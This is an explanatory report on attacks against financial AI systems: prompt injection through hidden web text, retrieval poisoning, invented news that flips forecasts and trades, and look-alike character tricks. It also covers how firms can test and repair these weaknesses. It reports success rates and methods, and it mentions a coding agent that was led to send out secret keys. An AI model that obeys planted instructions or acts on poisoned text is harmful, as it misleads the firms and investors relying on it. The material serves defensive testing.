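An attacker who steals data has to get it out of the victim's network, but an attacker in a market can take a position beforehand, as Jakob did with Emulex, and collect the profit through an ordinary brokerage account. This isn't always profitable. Wang and Saxena's agent, with $10,000 of capital and $10,000 of borrowed money, placed about $16,000 of orders in response to each false report of good news. Orders of that size barely move a large company's share price, so a profitable attack needs many agents, an agent that trades larger sums, or a thinly traded share.

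Trades also happen too fast for review. By the time somebody reads the fund's log, its orders have executed and can't be undone from a backup, whereas a company can often restore its database that way after a SQL injection.

An attack may not cause a visible loss. When Wang and Saxena ran the GPT-4o-mini agent on historical prices for six shares, a single false report raised the final value of the account by an average of $30 for good news and $125 for bad news. Ordinary price movements had outweighed the effect of the attack, so a risk manager watching for losses would have found nothing to investigate, even though the attacker had chosen the trade.

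### Many of these flaws are ordinary

There is reason to doubt that these weaknesses are a new class of vulnerability. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines 11 real attacks on AI products and finds that each violated at least one long-established security principle. In one case, a hidden instruction in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys and send them out through a common network command. The product required human approval for many such commands but mistakenly exempted this one. Removing the exemption closes that route regardless of what the model has read.

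Ordinary software controls can address much of the attack surface of a financial system. Before the model reads anything, software can delete text hidden from human readers and replace look-alike characters from other alphabets with standard ones. A firm can allow only tool servers it has approved and block any whose descriptions change. It can also restrict who may edit a position file and compare the file with the broker's records before each order. The false entries that model-written text could create in TradingAgents' decision log closely resemble SQL injection, and storing each entry as a separate record would prevent them.

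These repairs are cheap and testable, but a firm that classifies them all as "AI risk" may never make them. None of them stops a false sentence in a news story from misleading the system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that false data could still corrupt an agent's actions even if the agent followed no outside instructions.

### A rule for sorting

An attack's label is a poor guide to who should fix the underlying flaw. Simon Willison (2026), who coined the term "prompt injection", reclassified one attack on a coding agent after a reader pointed out that the model had not followed a malicious instruction. His advice to isolate such agents and restrict their network access was just as useful after the change.

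A practical way to classify a weakness is by whether and how it can be repaired. The assessor first asks whether a change to code or permissions would stop the attack, however the attacker words it, without blocking genuine inputs. If so, the weakness is an ordinary software flaw, and the firm should repair it and retest. If not, the response depends on what the attacker's text contains. If it gives the model an instruction, the firm should restrict what the model can do after reading text from outsiders and keep measuring how often the instruction works. If it contains only a false claim, the firm has to check the claim against evidence from outside the text and limit the size of the trade in case the check misses the falsehood. One attack can combine several problems, so the assessor repeats these questions for any part of the attack that still works after each repair.

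Suppose a fund's language model reads a news page containing invisible text that tells AI systems to sell Brackwater Foods. The fund can fix this like an ordinary software flaw, by filtering out text that a human reader wouldn't see. But the filter won't remove the same instruction in visible type, so the fund still has to manage the risk that the model will follow it.

Now suppose an intruder edits the fund's copy of its positions so that the order agent acts as if the fund owns no Brackwater shares. The model can't detect the change, but it doesn't need to, because this is an ordinary flaw that write permissions and a comparison with the broker's records deal with completely, provided that those records are right.

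A company seeking investment sends a fund a document with a visible sentence asking AI tools to leave the company's debts out of any summary. Genuine documents also contain requests, such as a note to disregard an earlier draft, so the fund cannot delete every sentence that sounds like an instruction. It can stop its AI assistant from saving answers based on such documents where the agent that places orders will read them. It can also test the assistant on the document many times to see how often its summary omits the debts.

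Finally, an unknown account posts that inspectors have closed Brackwater's main factory. The post is false, but it contains nothing hidden and no instructions. The fund can look for a notice from the inspectors and limit any order until it finds one. The lack of a notice wouldn't prove the post false, because a real closure might take hours to appear on an official site.

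## Testing what the system retrieves

Retrieval poisoning means placing documents where a system's search will find them in order to change the system's answer. A false post about Brackwater's factory, for example, can mislead the fund's research assistant only if a search returns the post and the model follows it. A tester should measure these two steps separately, because the first depends largely on the search software and the second on the model. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted altered news in a simulation of Bitcoin trading. Their items made up 69% of what the agent retrieved, but only 27% of its decisions changed.

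### Early attacks on document stores

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, stated the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks M questions and a false answer for each, then looks for the set of planted texts Γ that maximises

(1/M) × Σ 1[answer to question i = the attacker's answer to question i]

The model answers each question from the k passages that rank highest in the genuine store and Γ combined. The result is the share of answers that match the attacker's chosen answer. This is stricter than counting every changed decision, because it excludes errors the attacker did not choose.

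Nobody can search all possible texts, so Zou and colleagues built each one from two parts, one to make it resemble the question and one to support the false answer. With five texts per question in a store of millions, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. The models tested, which included GPT-4, PaLM 2 and LLaMA-2, are now old, but the comparisons still show that neither part is enough alone. When Zou and colleagues planted only copies of the question, the search returned them every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer in just 3% of cases. When they planted texts tuned only to force the answer, the search never returned them, and the model gave that answer in 2% of cases.

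The 90% figure is weak evidence about financial systems today. The model read five passages per question and the attacker planted five, so on one dataset 96% of what the model read came from the attacker. The search also had no reranker. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) added one trained only on ordinary documents, and the attack's success rate against Llama3-8B fell from 72.6% to 34.8%. The success rate of planted instructions fell from 67.2% to 2.4%. But the rate for plain false text without a copy of the question, the closest in the comparison to a fake news story, fell only from 37.0% to 27.6%. Texts that Yang and colleagues wrote to suit the reranker were highly effective again.

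Splitting documents into passages can also weaken an attack. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) divided the best passage's similarity to the question by the whole document's similarity to it. At their smallest passage size, the PoisonedRAG attack had a median ratio of 0.32, meaning it lost most of its similarity to the question. An attack designed with splitting in mind had a ratio of 0.81. A planted text short enough to fit in one passage would avoid this loss. A firm therefore can't assume that a paper's attack success rate applies to its own system if the paper's system splits and ranks documents differently.

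PoisonedRAG needs new texts for every question. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacks many questions at once by sorting them into groups with similar vectors and writing one text per group. It keeps the groups about equal in size because one text cannot resemble too many questions. With 100 planted texts against 500 questions, at least one planted text reached the model for 93.2% of questions on average, and 81.2% of answers met the attacker's goal. The largest of the four stores held nearly 48 million passages. The attack also worked against 2,000 questions.

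This attacker needs a copy of the embedding model that the search uses, which is easy to get if the model is public. The planted texts mostly carried an instruction, such as to include a certain web link, and the same instruction was used for every question. For a bank, a link to a fake login page appearing in answers on every subject is therefore a greater concern than false opinions on 500 different companies. Giving the language model more passages to read weakened PoisonedRAG but strengthened this attack, because it raised the chance of including a planted passage. Geng and colleagues tested Llama models and OpenAI models up to GPT-4o, so the answer rates are dated.

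### An attacker who can only publish

Zhang and Stadie studied an attacker who has no embedding model and can only publish text. They tested this attacker on 183 questions about share returns and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases, whose outcomes were already known. For each period they froze an archive of genuine 2026 news containing between about 2,900 and 4,500 passages of 220 words. A model that was not being tested wrote one false news report per question. The false reports contained no instructions. Those about shares also gave no price or forecast, so the forecasting model had to infer the event's effect on the share.

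The five models were Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 and the Flash versions of Gemini 3.7 and GLM-5.3. In forced runs, Zhang and Stadie put the false article first among the five passages the model read. In natural runs, they added it to the archive and let the system search as usual. They measured exposure, the share of runs in which the attacker's document reaches the model's context. They also measured reversal, the share of forecasts opposing the attacker's direction that switch to it.

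| Result | Stock questions | Prediction-market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal with the false article forced into the context | 82% | 74% |
| Reversal with no false article in the context | 17% | 5% |
| Decisions that differ after a forced false article | 64% | 52% |
| Decisions that differ after a forced genuine article | 22% | 17% |

The 82% figure pools three of the five models. All five were vulnerable, with reversal rates ranging from 75% (Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash) to 97% (Grok 4.20). On prediction markets, the reversal rate was 88% for politics and 83% for economic releases, but only 51% for sports. The effect was also weaker for longer-range forecasts. On a separate set of stock questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, one article reversed 72% of seven-day forecasts and 54% of thirty-day ones.

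The second row of the table matters because a model's forecast can change sign between two identical runs, especially when it is close to zero. The last row tests whether any new article would have had the same effect. A genuine article in the same position changed about a third as many decisions, so most of the effect came from the false claim. However, the genuine articles were ones the search had missed, whereas the false ones were written to bear directly on their questions. A true report of an equally important event should have moved the forecasts just as far, and might have done so, so the result doesn't show that the models reason badly.

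### Asking the models whether an article is fabricated

Zhang and Stadie tested whether models could screen out false passages before using them. They showed four of the models each passage on its own, with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the false articles but also 46% of the genuine ones, ranging from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5. Each context held one false passage and four genuine ones, so nearly two of every three flagged passages were real news. That proportion would be far higher in a live feed, where false stories are much rarer.

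The difference between 98% and 46% does show, however, that the models could detect differences between the false articles and the genuine ones. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one in 94% of contexts. They could rank passages by how suspicious they looked but had no reliable threshold for rejecting one, since an event that happened after a model's training is unfamiliar to it whether real or invented.

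The models' limited suspicion also rarely kept them from relying on the invented event. In 95% of forecasts from a single search, the written reasoning cited the event as a reason, and it expressed doubt that the event was real in only 6%. The prompt had warned that the evidence might be unreliable and instructed the models to weigh it critically, so adding such a warning to a system's instructions is evidently a weak control.

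### How often the search finds the article

In the natural runs, the type of search made a large difference. These are the exposure rates for five designs, each of which makes one forecast, usually from five passages:

| Search design | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Vector search alone | 2% |
| Vector search in up to three rounds | 3% |
| Vector search, with a model grading each passage | 3% |
| Three queries written by the model | 4% |
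| Keyword and vector search, then a reranker | 15% |

Many firms use the design with the highest exposure because it finds relevant material best. An article about the right company and event contains the right keywords, and a reranker scores it highly for staying on the subject. A reranker can therefore push the awkward texts of 2024 down the ranking and move a well-written false story up. Exposure in this design also varied from 7% to 29% between periods, depending on how much genuine news competed with the article. A test in a single quiet or busy fortnight could therefore be badly misleading.

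Publishing more copies of the same article helped the attacker very little. Going from one copy to eight raised exposure from 21% to 28%, since the copies mostly competed for the same searches. Covering one invented event in four different articles, one each on earnings, a competitor, the share price and the wider economy, helped much more, raising exposure from 25% to 59%. The fund's assistant might research Brackwater by searching for its profits or for food companies in general, and an attacker who covers several angles doesn't need to know which. Reversal in these runs rose from 26% to 42%, although with only 44 questions that increase could be chance.

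A system that runs many searches approaches a question from several angles, which makes it more likely to find a false article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions: the AIA Forecaster, from a laboratory at the hedge fund Bridgewater, and a system that xAI built around Grok. The first has ten agents that search separately and a supervisor that reads their forecasts, and the second averages eight independent forecasts. The false article reached at least one agent in 88% of the first system's runs and at least one forecast in 90% of the second's, compared with 17% for a single search on the same questions.

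Extra reading weakened the article's effect, but how much depended on the model. In the AIA design, an agent read about 22 passages rather than five, and forced reversal was 54%, compared with 80% for a single search with the same three models. When Grok 4.20 ran inside the two systems, reversal was 96% and 93%. The supervisor mentioned thin sourcing in its written reasoning in 29% of attacked runs, but replaced the agents' average with its own forecast in only 10 of 300. It could do so only when its confidence was high, and doubt about a source tends to lower confidence.

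The 90% figure was measured on small archives that replaced the vendors' live web search. On the open web, a false article would compete with far more articles, though it could also appear in more searches. Zhang and Stadie did not test this because it would have meant publishing false financial news.

### Two false articles that disagree

The pair of opposed false articles mentioned earlier did not make the forecasts cautious. Zhang and Stadie counted how many forecasts were too small for a user to act on. The share was 68% with no attack, 30% with one false article and 31% with two opposed articles. With the opposed pair, the typical forecast was nearly twice as large as with no attack. The forecast followed the direction of the first article in 44% of runs, down from 86% when that article appeared alone.

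In one extreme case, GLM-5.3 Flash read two invented stories about Texas Instruments, one about a huge supply contract and one about an antitrust suit. It forecast a rise of 4.0% when the contract story came first and a fall of 6.5% when the antitrust story came first. On average, putting an article first made a difference of about nine percentage points, and the article's content had a larger effect.

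The models mentioned the contradiction in their reasoning in 83% of these runs, but none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, found the same pattern in advice on health, finance and other subjects. Models acknowledged that documents conflicted but still recommended the dangerous course. Instructions to admit uncertainty made one model safer and another less safe. Most of these models were small and the automated judges often disagreed with people, so the pattern is better supported than any particular rate. A tester therefore can't treat a sentence about "conflicting reports" in an answer as a sign of safety, and has to compare the recommendation or the number with the clean run.

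### Why average accuracy looks normal

A firm that monitors only the average accuracy of its forecasts might miss an attack. On the stock questions, the forecasts had the right direction 48% of the time without the forced article and 52% with it. This small difference is the net result of two large changes in opposite directions.

| Questions | Accuracy without the article | Accuracy with the article |
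|---|---|---|
| The article's direction turned out wrong (87) | 50% | 15% |
| The article's direction turned out right (96) | 46% | 86% |
| All (183) | 48% | 52% |

The attacker wrote before anyone knew the outcome and was right about half the time, so the gains and losses cancelled out. The forecaster ended up as accurate as the attacker. A fund that tracked its assistant's accuracy would see nothing unusual, even though someone who knew the direction of the forecasts in advance could trade ahead of them. The fund would learn more by logging which passage each answer relied on and looking for answers that depend on a single new article.

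### The same attack on small open models

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, published in September 2026, Lu and Zhang tested the same kind of attacker on a much larger archive of 17.4 million news articles. They used 500 resolved ForecastBench questions and three forecasting systems built on open models with seven or eight billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B). Of the forecasts that started on the opposite side of 50% from the attacker's goal, one article moved 56% across, five moved around 70%, and ten moved 89%.

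Lu and Zhang ran two controls. When they repeated a clean run, 12% of forecasts crossed the line by chance. When they added five articles that favoured neither outcome, 30% of forecasts in one of the systems moved upwards, because these small models treated almost any coverage of an event as a sign that it would happen. Part of the raw effect therefore came from adding relevant text, as it did in Zhang and Stadie's runs with genuine articles. In both studies, the false claim accounted for most of the rest of the effect.

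Lu and Zhang's searches returned a planted article for 84% of question-and-article pairs, although their archive was thousands of times larger than Zhang and Stadie's. Lu and Zhang's systems ran six searches for each question and kept 20 articles in all, so their result is more comparable to the many-agent systems' exposure rate of about 90% than to the rate for a single search for five passages. The similar rates suggest that broad searching leads to high exposure even in a large archive.

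The studies also seem to disagree about volume, since additional articles helped Lu and Zhang's attacker a great deal. This is probably because their articles were written from eight editorial angles, such as a breaking report or an expert discussion. That would be consistent with Zhang and Stadie's finding that paraphrases helped little while different framings helped a lot.

Lu and Zhang tested the effect of publisher names by labelling the same articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure sites or the outlets most common in the archive. The average shift in probability was 0.21 with each label, so the publisher's name made no difference to the average. A firm should not assume, without testing, that the name will affect a larger model's output much.

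One of the systems had stricter settings, with a warning against speculative reports and a limit of five highly relevant documents. It was more accurate than the looser system when there was no attack, but an attacker could sway it more easily. The strict filter removed more genuine articles than planted ones, so the attacker supplied an average of 3.7 of its five documents, compared with 4.1 of ten in the looser system. A firm that tunes its search only for accuracy on clean data could also make its system easier to manipulate without knowing it.

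Unlike Zhang and Stadie, Lu and Zhang found that an attack could make forecasts less accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so a lower score is better. When the attacker always opposed the clean forecast, the stricter system's score worsened from 0.18 to 0.37. But an attacker can also control a system's answers while improving its score. When the attacker always pushed towards "no", the score improved slightly, from 0.184 to 0.177, because 85% of the questions resolved that way.

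### Working out the end-to-end rate

A firm needs to know how often an attack succeeds when nobody forces the article into the context. If e is exposure, r is reversal when the search returns the article, and f is the floor, the rate at which forecasts reverse without it, then

end-to-end reversal ≈ e × r + (1 − e) × f

For the design with keyword search, vector search and a reranker, Zhang and Stadie measured 15%, 76% and 20%:

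0.15 × 0.76 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.114 + 0.170 = 0.284

About 28% of opposed forecasts should end up on the attacker's side, but 20% would have done so anyway, so the attack adds only about 8 percentage points. Reporting the 28% alone would overstate the damage more than threefold.

The observed rates for one article were 27.8%, 26.2% and 33% in three subsets of the questions. Exposure in those subsets was 21%, 25% and 17%, so the rates' closeness to the estimate for 15% exposure doesn't show that the formula is accurate. At the actual exposure rates, the formula gives 32%, 34% and 29%, which are off by four to eight points. Errors of that size are unsurprising because each subset had 75 questions or fewer. The estimate is still good enough to distinguish an attack that adds five points from one that adds fifty.

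The estimate fails if the exposure rate e and the reversal rate r describe different situations. For the AIA Forecaster, 88% exposure and 54% forced reversal would give a reversal rate of 48% before adding the floor, but the observed rate was 33%. Exposure counted any run in which at least one of the ten agents read the article, while the forced runs showed it to every agent. A firm with a multi-agent system should record how many agents read the article and measure reversal for that number.

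For a single search, exposure is the easiest part to change and the most likely to change by accident. If exposure in the example rose from 15% to 59%, as it might with several framings, the formula would give a rate of 53% with the same model. Zhang and Stadie observed a rate of 42% with four framings, which is lower but still well above the result for one article.

### A test on the firm's own index

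A firm can run a smaller version of these experiments without publishing anything. It should test on a sealed copy of its document store, frozen at a past date, and use the same passage sizes, embedding model, reranker and language model as the live system. The test system also needs its own store for saved answers. The example fund's assistant saves its answers and the order agent reads them, so a test that wrote to the live store could put a false story in the fund's real records.

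*RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) shows a convenient way to arrange the documents. It kept clean and corrupted versions in one index, tagged each version, and used a filter at search time to control which ones the system could see, so all runs used the same index and search settings. One of the five models tested, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 42.3% of exam-style questions correctly without documents, 98.6% with clean ones and 27% with factually corrupted ones. These corrupted runs hid all the clean documents, which makes them a worst case. For natural runs, the firm's filter should show the planted article together with all the genuine material.

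The tester then collects real questions from analysts and reduces each answer to something comparable, such as a forecast return or a verdict that credit risk has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Before any run, the tester decides which way the attacker wants to push each answer, the smallest change that would matter to a user, and the result that would count as a failure. Otherwise the tester could too easily choose a threshold afterwards that the system passes. A colleague should read every false article to check that it contains no instructions and does not describe a real event.

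| Run | What the system can see | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, twice | Genuine documents | The floor |
| Forced, false | One false article at the top of the context | Reversal when the model reads it |
| Forced, genuine | One unused genuine article in the same place | The effect of any new article |
| Natural, one article | Genuine documents and the false article | Exposure and end-to-end reversal |
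| Natural, several framings | Genuine documents and four versions of the story | Exposure to a more determined attacker |

Natural runs alone would require many questions. Suppose the tester uses 200 questions, the search returns the article for 15% of them, and half of the forecasts for those questions oppose the attacker. Only 15 forecasts could then reverse. If 11 do, the 95% confidence interval for the true reversal rate is about 48% to 89%. Forced runs on the same 200 questions would give about 100 such forecasts, and if 76 reversed, the interval would narrow to between 67% and 83%.

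The tester should repeat the natural runs with archives from several periods, including one with heavy news about the companies concerned. Varying the passage size and the number of searches is also worthwhile, since a routine change to either could alter exposure. Runs that share a question are not independent, so the tester should calculate any confidence interval with the question, not the individual run, as the unit.

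Systems that search the live web need a different method, because the firm can't freeze the web or plant a story there. For the forced runs, its engineers can insert the false article into the search results before the model reads them. They can measure exposure only indirectly, such as by counting how often the context contains a page from a site the firm has never used before or a press release that anyone could have paid to distribute. This gives a rough idea of how open the system is to content from strangers, but not the chance that a particular false story gets through.

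The firm should keep the questions, articles and results, and rerun the test whenever it changes the model, the search or the context size. The clean runs also provide a baseline for judging defences such as passage filtering and partitioned retrieval, which can change answers even when nobody is attacking.

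## Testing sentiment tools and trading agents with altered or invented news

Sentiment tools and trading agents often act without an analyst who could stop a bad forecast before it leads to a trade, so an assessor has to trace the effect of a misleading text through to the order. Some researchers have altered genuine headlines so that the software misinterpreted them, and others have invented stories that the software interpreted correctly but should not have treated as true.

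### Headlines that look unchanged

Rizvani and colleagues altered real headlines in two ways that a human reader would not notice. The first replaces a few letters in a company's name with look-alikes, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". Software treats these as different characters, so it may not recognise the company and may leave the headline out of the company's score. The second adds a phrase about losses and layoffs to the web page, formatted so that browsers don't display it. A person sees only the original headline, but the model also reads the hidden phrase and may score good news as bad.

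The attacker in these tests is outside the trading system, for example a dishonest editor at a news site. They know one share that the system trades and can alter the headlines about it on only one day. The system traded ten large US companies with $1 million of simulated money from February 2024 to April 2025. Without an attack, it returned 19.2% over those 14 months, compared with 7.9% when it used only its price forecast, so the news signal was worth attacking. Rizvani and colleagues reran the simulation with both methods for each share and each day with news about it.

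When Rizvani and colleagues used FinBERT as the language model, look-alike characters broke the match between headline and company in 5,957 of 6,012 cases (99.1%). Hidden text reversed the sentiment of about two-thirds of headlines (67% in the paper's introduction, 65.6% in its results). FinBERT is a classifier that outputs sentiment labels, so it cannot follow the written instructions in their paper for matching headlines to companies. They do not explain how it did the matching, so the 99.1% figure is better evidence about their matching step than about FinBERT.

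They repeated the tests with other models, including these:

| Model | Correct matches, clean headlines | Correct matches, look-alike characters | Sentiment reversed by hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 36.0% | 45% |
| FinGPT | 93.2% | 12.8% | 84% |
| FinLLaMA | 90.9% | 11.2% | 85% |
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, recognised most of the swapped letters. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, still failed to match half of the headlines. The three models tuned for finance earned the highest returns on clean news but were among the easiest to fool, so a firm that chooses a model by its returns alone may choose a vulnerable one. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a firm would have to repeat the test on its own models.

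The repair for look-alike characters does not depend on the model. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a small program that changes Cyrillic look-alikes back to Latin letters before the matching step. It stopped every attack of this kind in their tests and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. It misses some other substitutes, such as a vertical bar for a lower-case "l". Replacing every vertical bar would damage genuine headlines that use it as a separator.

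### What one altered day cost

Look-alike characters reduced the FinBERT system's return by an average of 3.7 percentage points, and hidden text by 3.2. The worst case for both was an attack on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, which reduced the return by 17.7 points, to about 1.5%. This is the loss over the whole 14-month test, although Rizvani and colleagues call it a loss of annual return.

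The worst case is a poor guide to what an attacker could plan. Altering Nvidia's headlines one day later, on 29 February, raised the system's return by 4.6 points. An attack changes one day's trades, and every later trade then starts from different holdings and cash. Much of the final gain or loss therefore comes from price movements that the attacker could not have foreseen. The averages are more informative, but all the simulations replay the same 14 months. News was a profitable signal in that period, so losing it reduced returns. The same attack might have helped the fund in a period when trading on news lost money.

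Rizvani and colleagues also checked whether the software that collects headlines would remove the alterations. Three popular libraries for extracting text from web pages (Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio) kept the hidden words. A fourth, newspaper3k, removed some of them, and none of the four converted look-alike characters. The trading platforms QuantConnect and OpenBB and the simulation tool Backtrader did not substantially clean the text. Rizvani and colleagues notified the platforms' maintainers in September 2025.

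The researchers then surveyed practitioners, mostly at asset managers and hedge funds, and 27 of the 83 they invited replied. Nineteen said that using AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry. Twenty-four thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead such a system into a wrong trade. Because the researchers approached people individually, these shares may not hold for the industry as a whole.

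Sixteen of the 27 respondents said that data vendors prepare the news their models use, which limits how far the library results apply. At those firms, an altered character would have to remain after the vendor's processing to reach the model. Rizvani and colleagues did not test whether it would, because they altered headlines after buying them from the vendor Refinitiv. An assessor should therefore ask the vendor what it removes and, if the vendor has a test feed, check by sending a harmless altered headline through it.

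### Visible words that mislead a sentiment model

Cleaning up characters does not stop a manipulation made of ordinary words. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, a paper by Liu, Li and colleagues for the 2026 conference of the AI association AAAI, describes a two-stage method for finding visible text that makes a model mislabel a financial sentence. The first stage uses the model's internal calculations to find a string of tokens that, when added to the sentence, pushes the model towards the wrong label. The string is usually gibberish, so in the second stage another model rewrites it as fluent English.

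The attack fooled FinBERT up to 93.4% of the time. On Financial PhraseBank, a standard collection of about 5,000 news sentences labelled by experts, its average success rate was 92.5%, whereas an older method that swaps words for synonyms succeeded 7.0% of the time. The search in the first stage accounts for most of the attack's success, because a random search followed by the same rewriting succeeded only 12.3% of the time. A filter for improbable wording reduced the main attack's success rate only to 88.0%. Training FinBERT on adversarial examples reduced it to 75.0%.

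This attacker needs a copy of the model's weights. Anyone can download FinBERT, but a closed model or a firm's privately trained version would be much harder to attack this way, and Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not carry over. It is also unclear whether the added text leaves the meaning unchanged. Their evidence is a similarity score of 0.85 out of 1 between the vectors of the original and altered sentences, plus a language model's ratings of how natural the text sounds. But two sentences that differ only in whether profit rose or fell can also have very similar vectors. In some of the successful attacks, the added text may therefore have changed the news, and the model would have been right to change its label.

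The paper also reports attacks on three financial agents built on small open models. The accuracy of one, FinRobot running on Qwen3-8B, fell from 89% to 36%. The paper calls this 53-point fall an attack success rate of 53%, so the figure is not comparable with the share of decisions that an attack changes.

A model can also make the opposite error and keep its label when the meaning has changed. In *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, Cioboata and Bildea (2026) replaced terms such as "profit" with "loss" and "revenue" with "cost" in real news sentences, leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged. FinBERT gave the same label in 90.85% of eligible cases. Some of those labels may be defensible, since higher costs are not always bad news, but it is hard to justify keeping the label when a profit becomes a loss.

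This second failure makes a sentiment tool unreliable even on honest news. A company that truthfully reports growing losses could get a good score because the sentence resembles one about growing profits. A tester should therefore try both rewording that should leave the score unchanged and small edits that should reverse it.

### Invented news and a trading agent

A trading agent can interpret a news story correctly and still make the wrong trade if the story is false. Wang and Saxena measured how often this happens when an attacker can post on public channels but cannot see the agent's model or instructions. They instructed the small GPT-4o-mini agent described earlier to follow the price trend and tested it on 15 US stocks.

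In the main experiment they compared five techniques for writing false information:

| Technique | What the text contains | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | One concrete event, such as an executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| Invented indicators | A panel of made-up trading signals | 64.8% |
| Invented agreement | Several supposed sources that reach the same conclusion | 61.6% |
| Selected evidence | A few one-sided facts and a request to consider nothing else | 52.5% |
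| Mood | A claim that opinion has shifted, with no facts | 50.7% |

The test ran five wordings of each technique on 15 stocks, with ten repeats, for a total of 3,750 runs. The average success rate was 61.7%. In another 3,000 runs, planted instructions changed 13.8% of decisions. Instructions that claimed some special authority were the most effective, changing 22.8%. One of the four kinds of instruction tried to misuse tools that this agent doesn't have, and excluding it raises the average for instructions to 16.2%.

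A second experiment compared seven types of event in 990 runs. Regulatory and legal stories changed 67% of decisions, and stories about governance and insider dealing changed 64%. Stories about earnings, the economy, market structure and corporate actions such as takeovers each changed between 46% and 58%. Stories about market mood changed 26%. The individual event often mattered more than its type. Within the regulatory group, a rumour about export controls changed 87% of decisions, while a report of an SEC investigation changed 29%.

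Wang and Saxena tested techniques and event types with separate sets of texts, although they describe their design as crossing the two. The results therefore cannot show whether, for example, a regulatory story works better as a single fact or as something several sources supposedly agree on. Smaller experiments that varied one condition at a time bring the total to roughly 10,000 decisions.

A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of the agent's decisions, while a false report of weak earnings changed 22%. The agent usually owned no shares and planned to do nothing, so good news could lead it to buy, but it often had nothing to sell in response to bad news. A tester who tried only bad news on such an agent would underestimate the risk.

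### What the agent was about to do

On the day of the main experiment, without any invented information, the agent decided to buy five of the stocks and hold (make no trade in) the other ten. Invented indicators changed 91% of the planned holds but only 12% of the planned purchases, which the agent's real indicators already supported. Invented facts changed 69% of the holds and all of the purchases.

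The overall success rate of a technique therefore depends on the mix of plans. If h is the share of decisions in which the agent would otherwise hold, then

success rate = h × (rate for planned holds) + (1 − h) × (rate for planned purchases)

With h at two-thirds, as in the experiment, this gives 65% for invented indicators and 79% for invented facts. Suppose a fund's agent plans to buy in 80% of its decisions instead, and the four underlying rates stay the same:

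- Invented indicators: 0.2 × 91% + 0.8 × 12% ≈ 28%
- Invented facts: 0.2 × 69% + 0.8 × 100% ≈ 94%

The same agent and the same texts would produce very different averages with a different mix of plans, so a firm should work out the mix in its own trading records before it compares its own rate with a published one.

The agent's trading style had a similar effect. In a test on five stocks, Wang and Saxena changed the agent's instructions from aggressive to conservative, and the attacks' average success rate fell from 70% to 28%. Under the conservative instructions, no attack succeeded on the three stocks the agent planned to hold, but 70% succeeded on the two it planned to buy.

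When the agent already owned shares, none of the attacks changed its decision, because it planned to sell in every such case, whether the position was in profit or at a loss. This doesn't show that the agent can resist manipulation, so a fund that keeps shares for months can't rely on the result.

### Target, wording and volume

Success rates varied more by stock than by technique, ranging from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. They averaged 68% when the agent had planned to hold the stock and 48% when it had planned to buy. This explains part of the variation, but not Microsoft's low rate, because the agent had planned to hold Microsoft. Each stock was tested on only one day, so it is unclear whether Microsoft is a difficult target in general or was one only on that day.

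The agent did check which company a story was about. When Wang and Saxena showed it a false story that named a different company, only 7% of decisions changed. For Nvidia, 32% changed, apparently because the agent treated news about other technology companies as relevant. A fund that holds several companies in one industry should test how false news about one affects decisions about the others.

Small changes in wording had a large effect. A false report that a chief executive had been arrested changed every decision when it mentioned a source and sounded urgent, but none when either cue was missing. Describing the news as unconfirmed reduced the false report's success rate by 60% to 80%, while the length of the text hardly mattered. Each version ran only five times on one stock, and the agent gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same input, so the test shows that these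 cues can decide a trade but doesn't measure how often they do.

It also seems to contradict *The Corroboration Illusion*, in which the publisher's name made no difference to forecasts. Wang and Saxena explain the difference by saying that attribution affects trading agents but not forecasters. It could also be due to method, since Wang and Saxena removed the source from the text, whereas Lu and Zhang swapped one publisher's name for another. Lu and Zhang's prompts also have a model condense each article into at most eight bullet points, which may have removed the cues before the forecast. A firm whose agent reads summaries should test wording on the summaries as well as on the original articles.

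Wang and Saxena added between 12 and 240 other headlines to the agent's news feed for three stocks, but the attack with the false item still succeeded in all 60 runs. The extra headlines were general economic news, repeated from a pool of twelve, and none was about the company in question. The experiment therefore shows that the model can pick out one relevant item from a lot of irrelevant text. It did not test systems that search for their news, where competing stories can keep a false article out of the context.

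### Objections to the 62%

The main agent is a single call to GPT-4o-mini, with no tools, memory or search. Wang and Saxena chose it for its speed and low cost, which matter more to private investors who trade on breaking news than to a fund that trades once a day.

They also tested newer models. In most of their runs, the false text came at the end of the news under a label that marked it as adversarial. In a smaller test, with twelve of the most effective texts and three stocks, they compared this with an unlabelled version at the top of the feed. The attack's success rate rose from 34% to 60% for GPT-4o-mini, from 67% to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and from 0% to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The label may not explain the whole difference, because the text's position changed too. Still, a tester who labels the attack text could conclude that a vulnerable model is immune.

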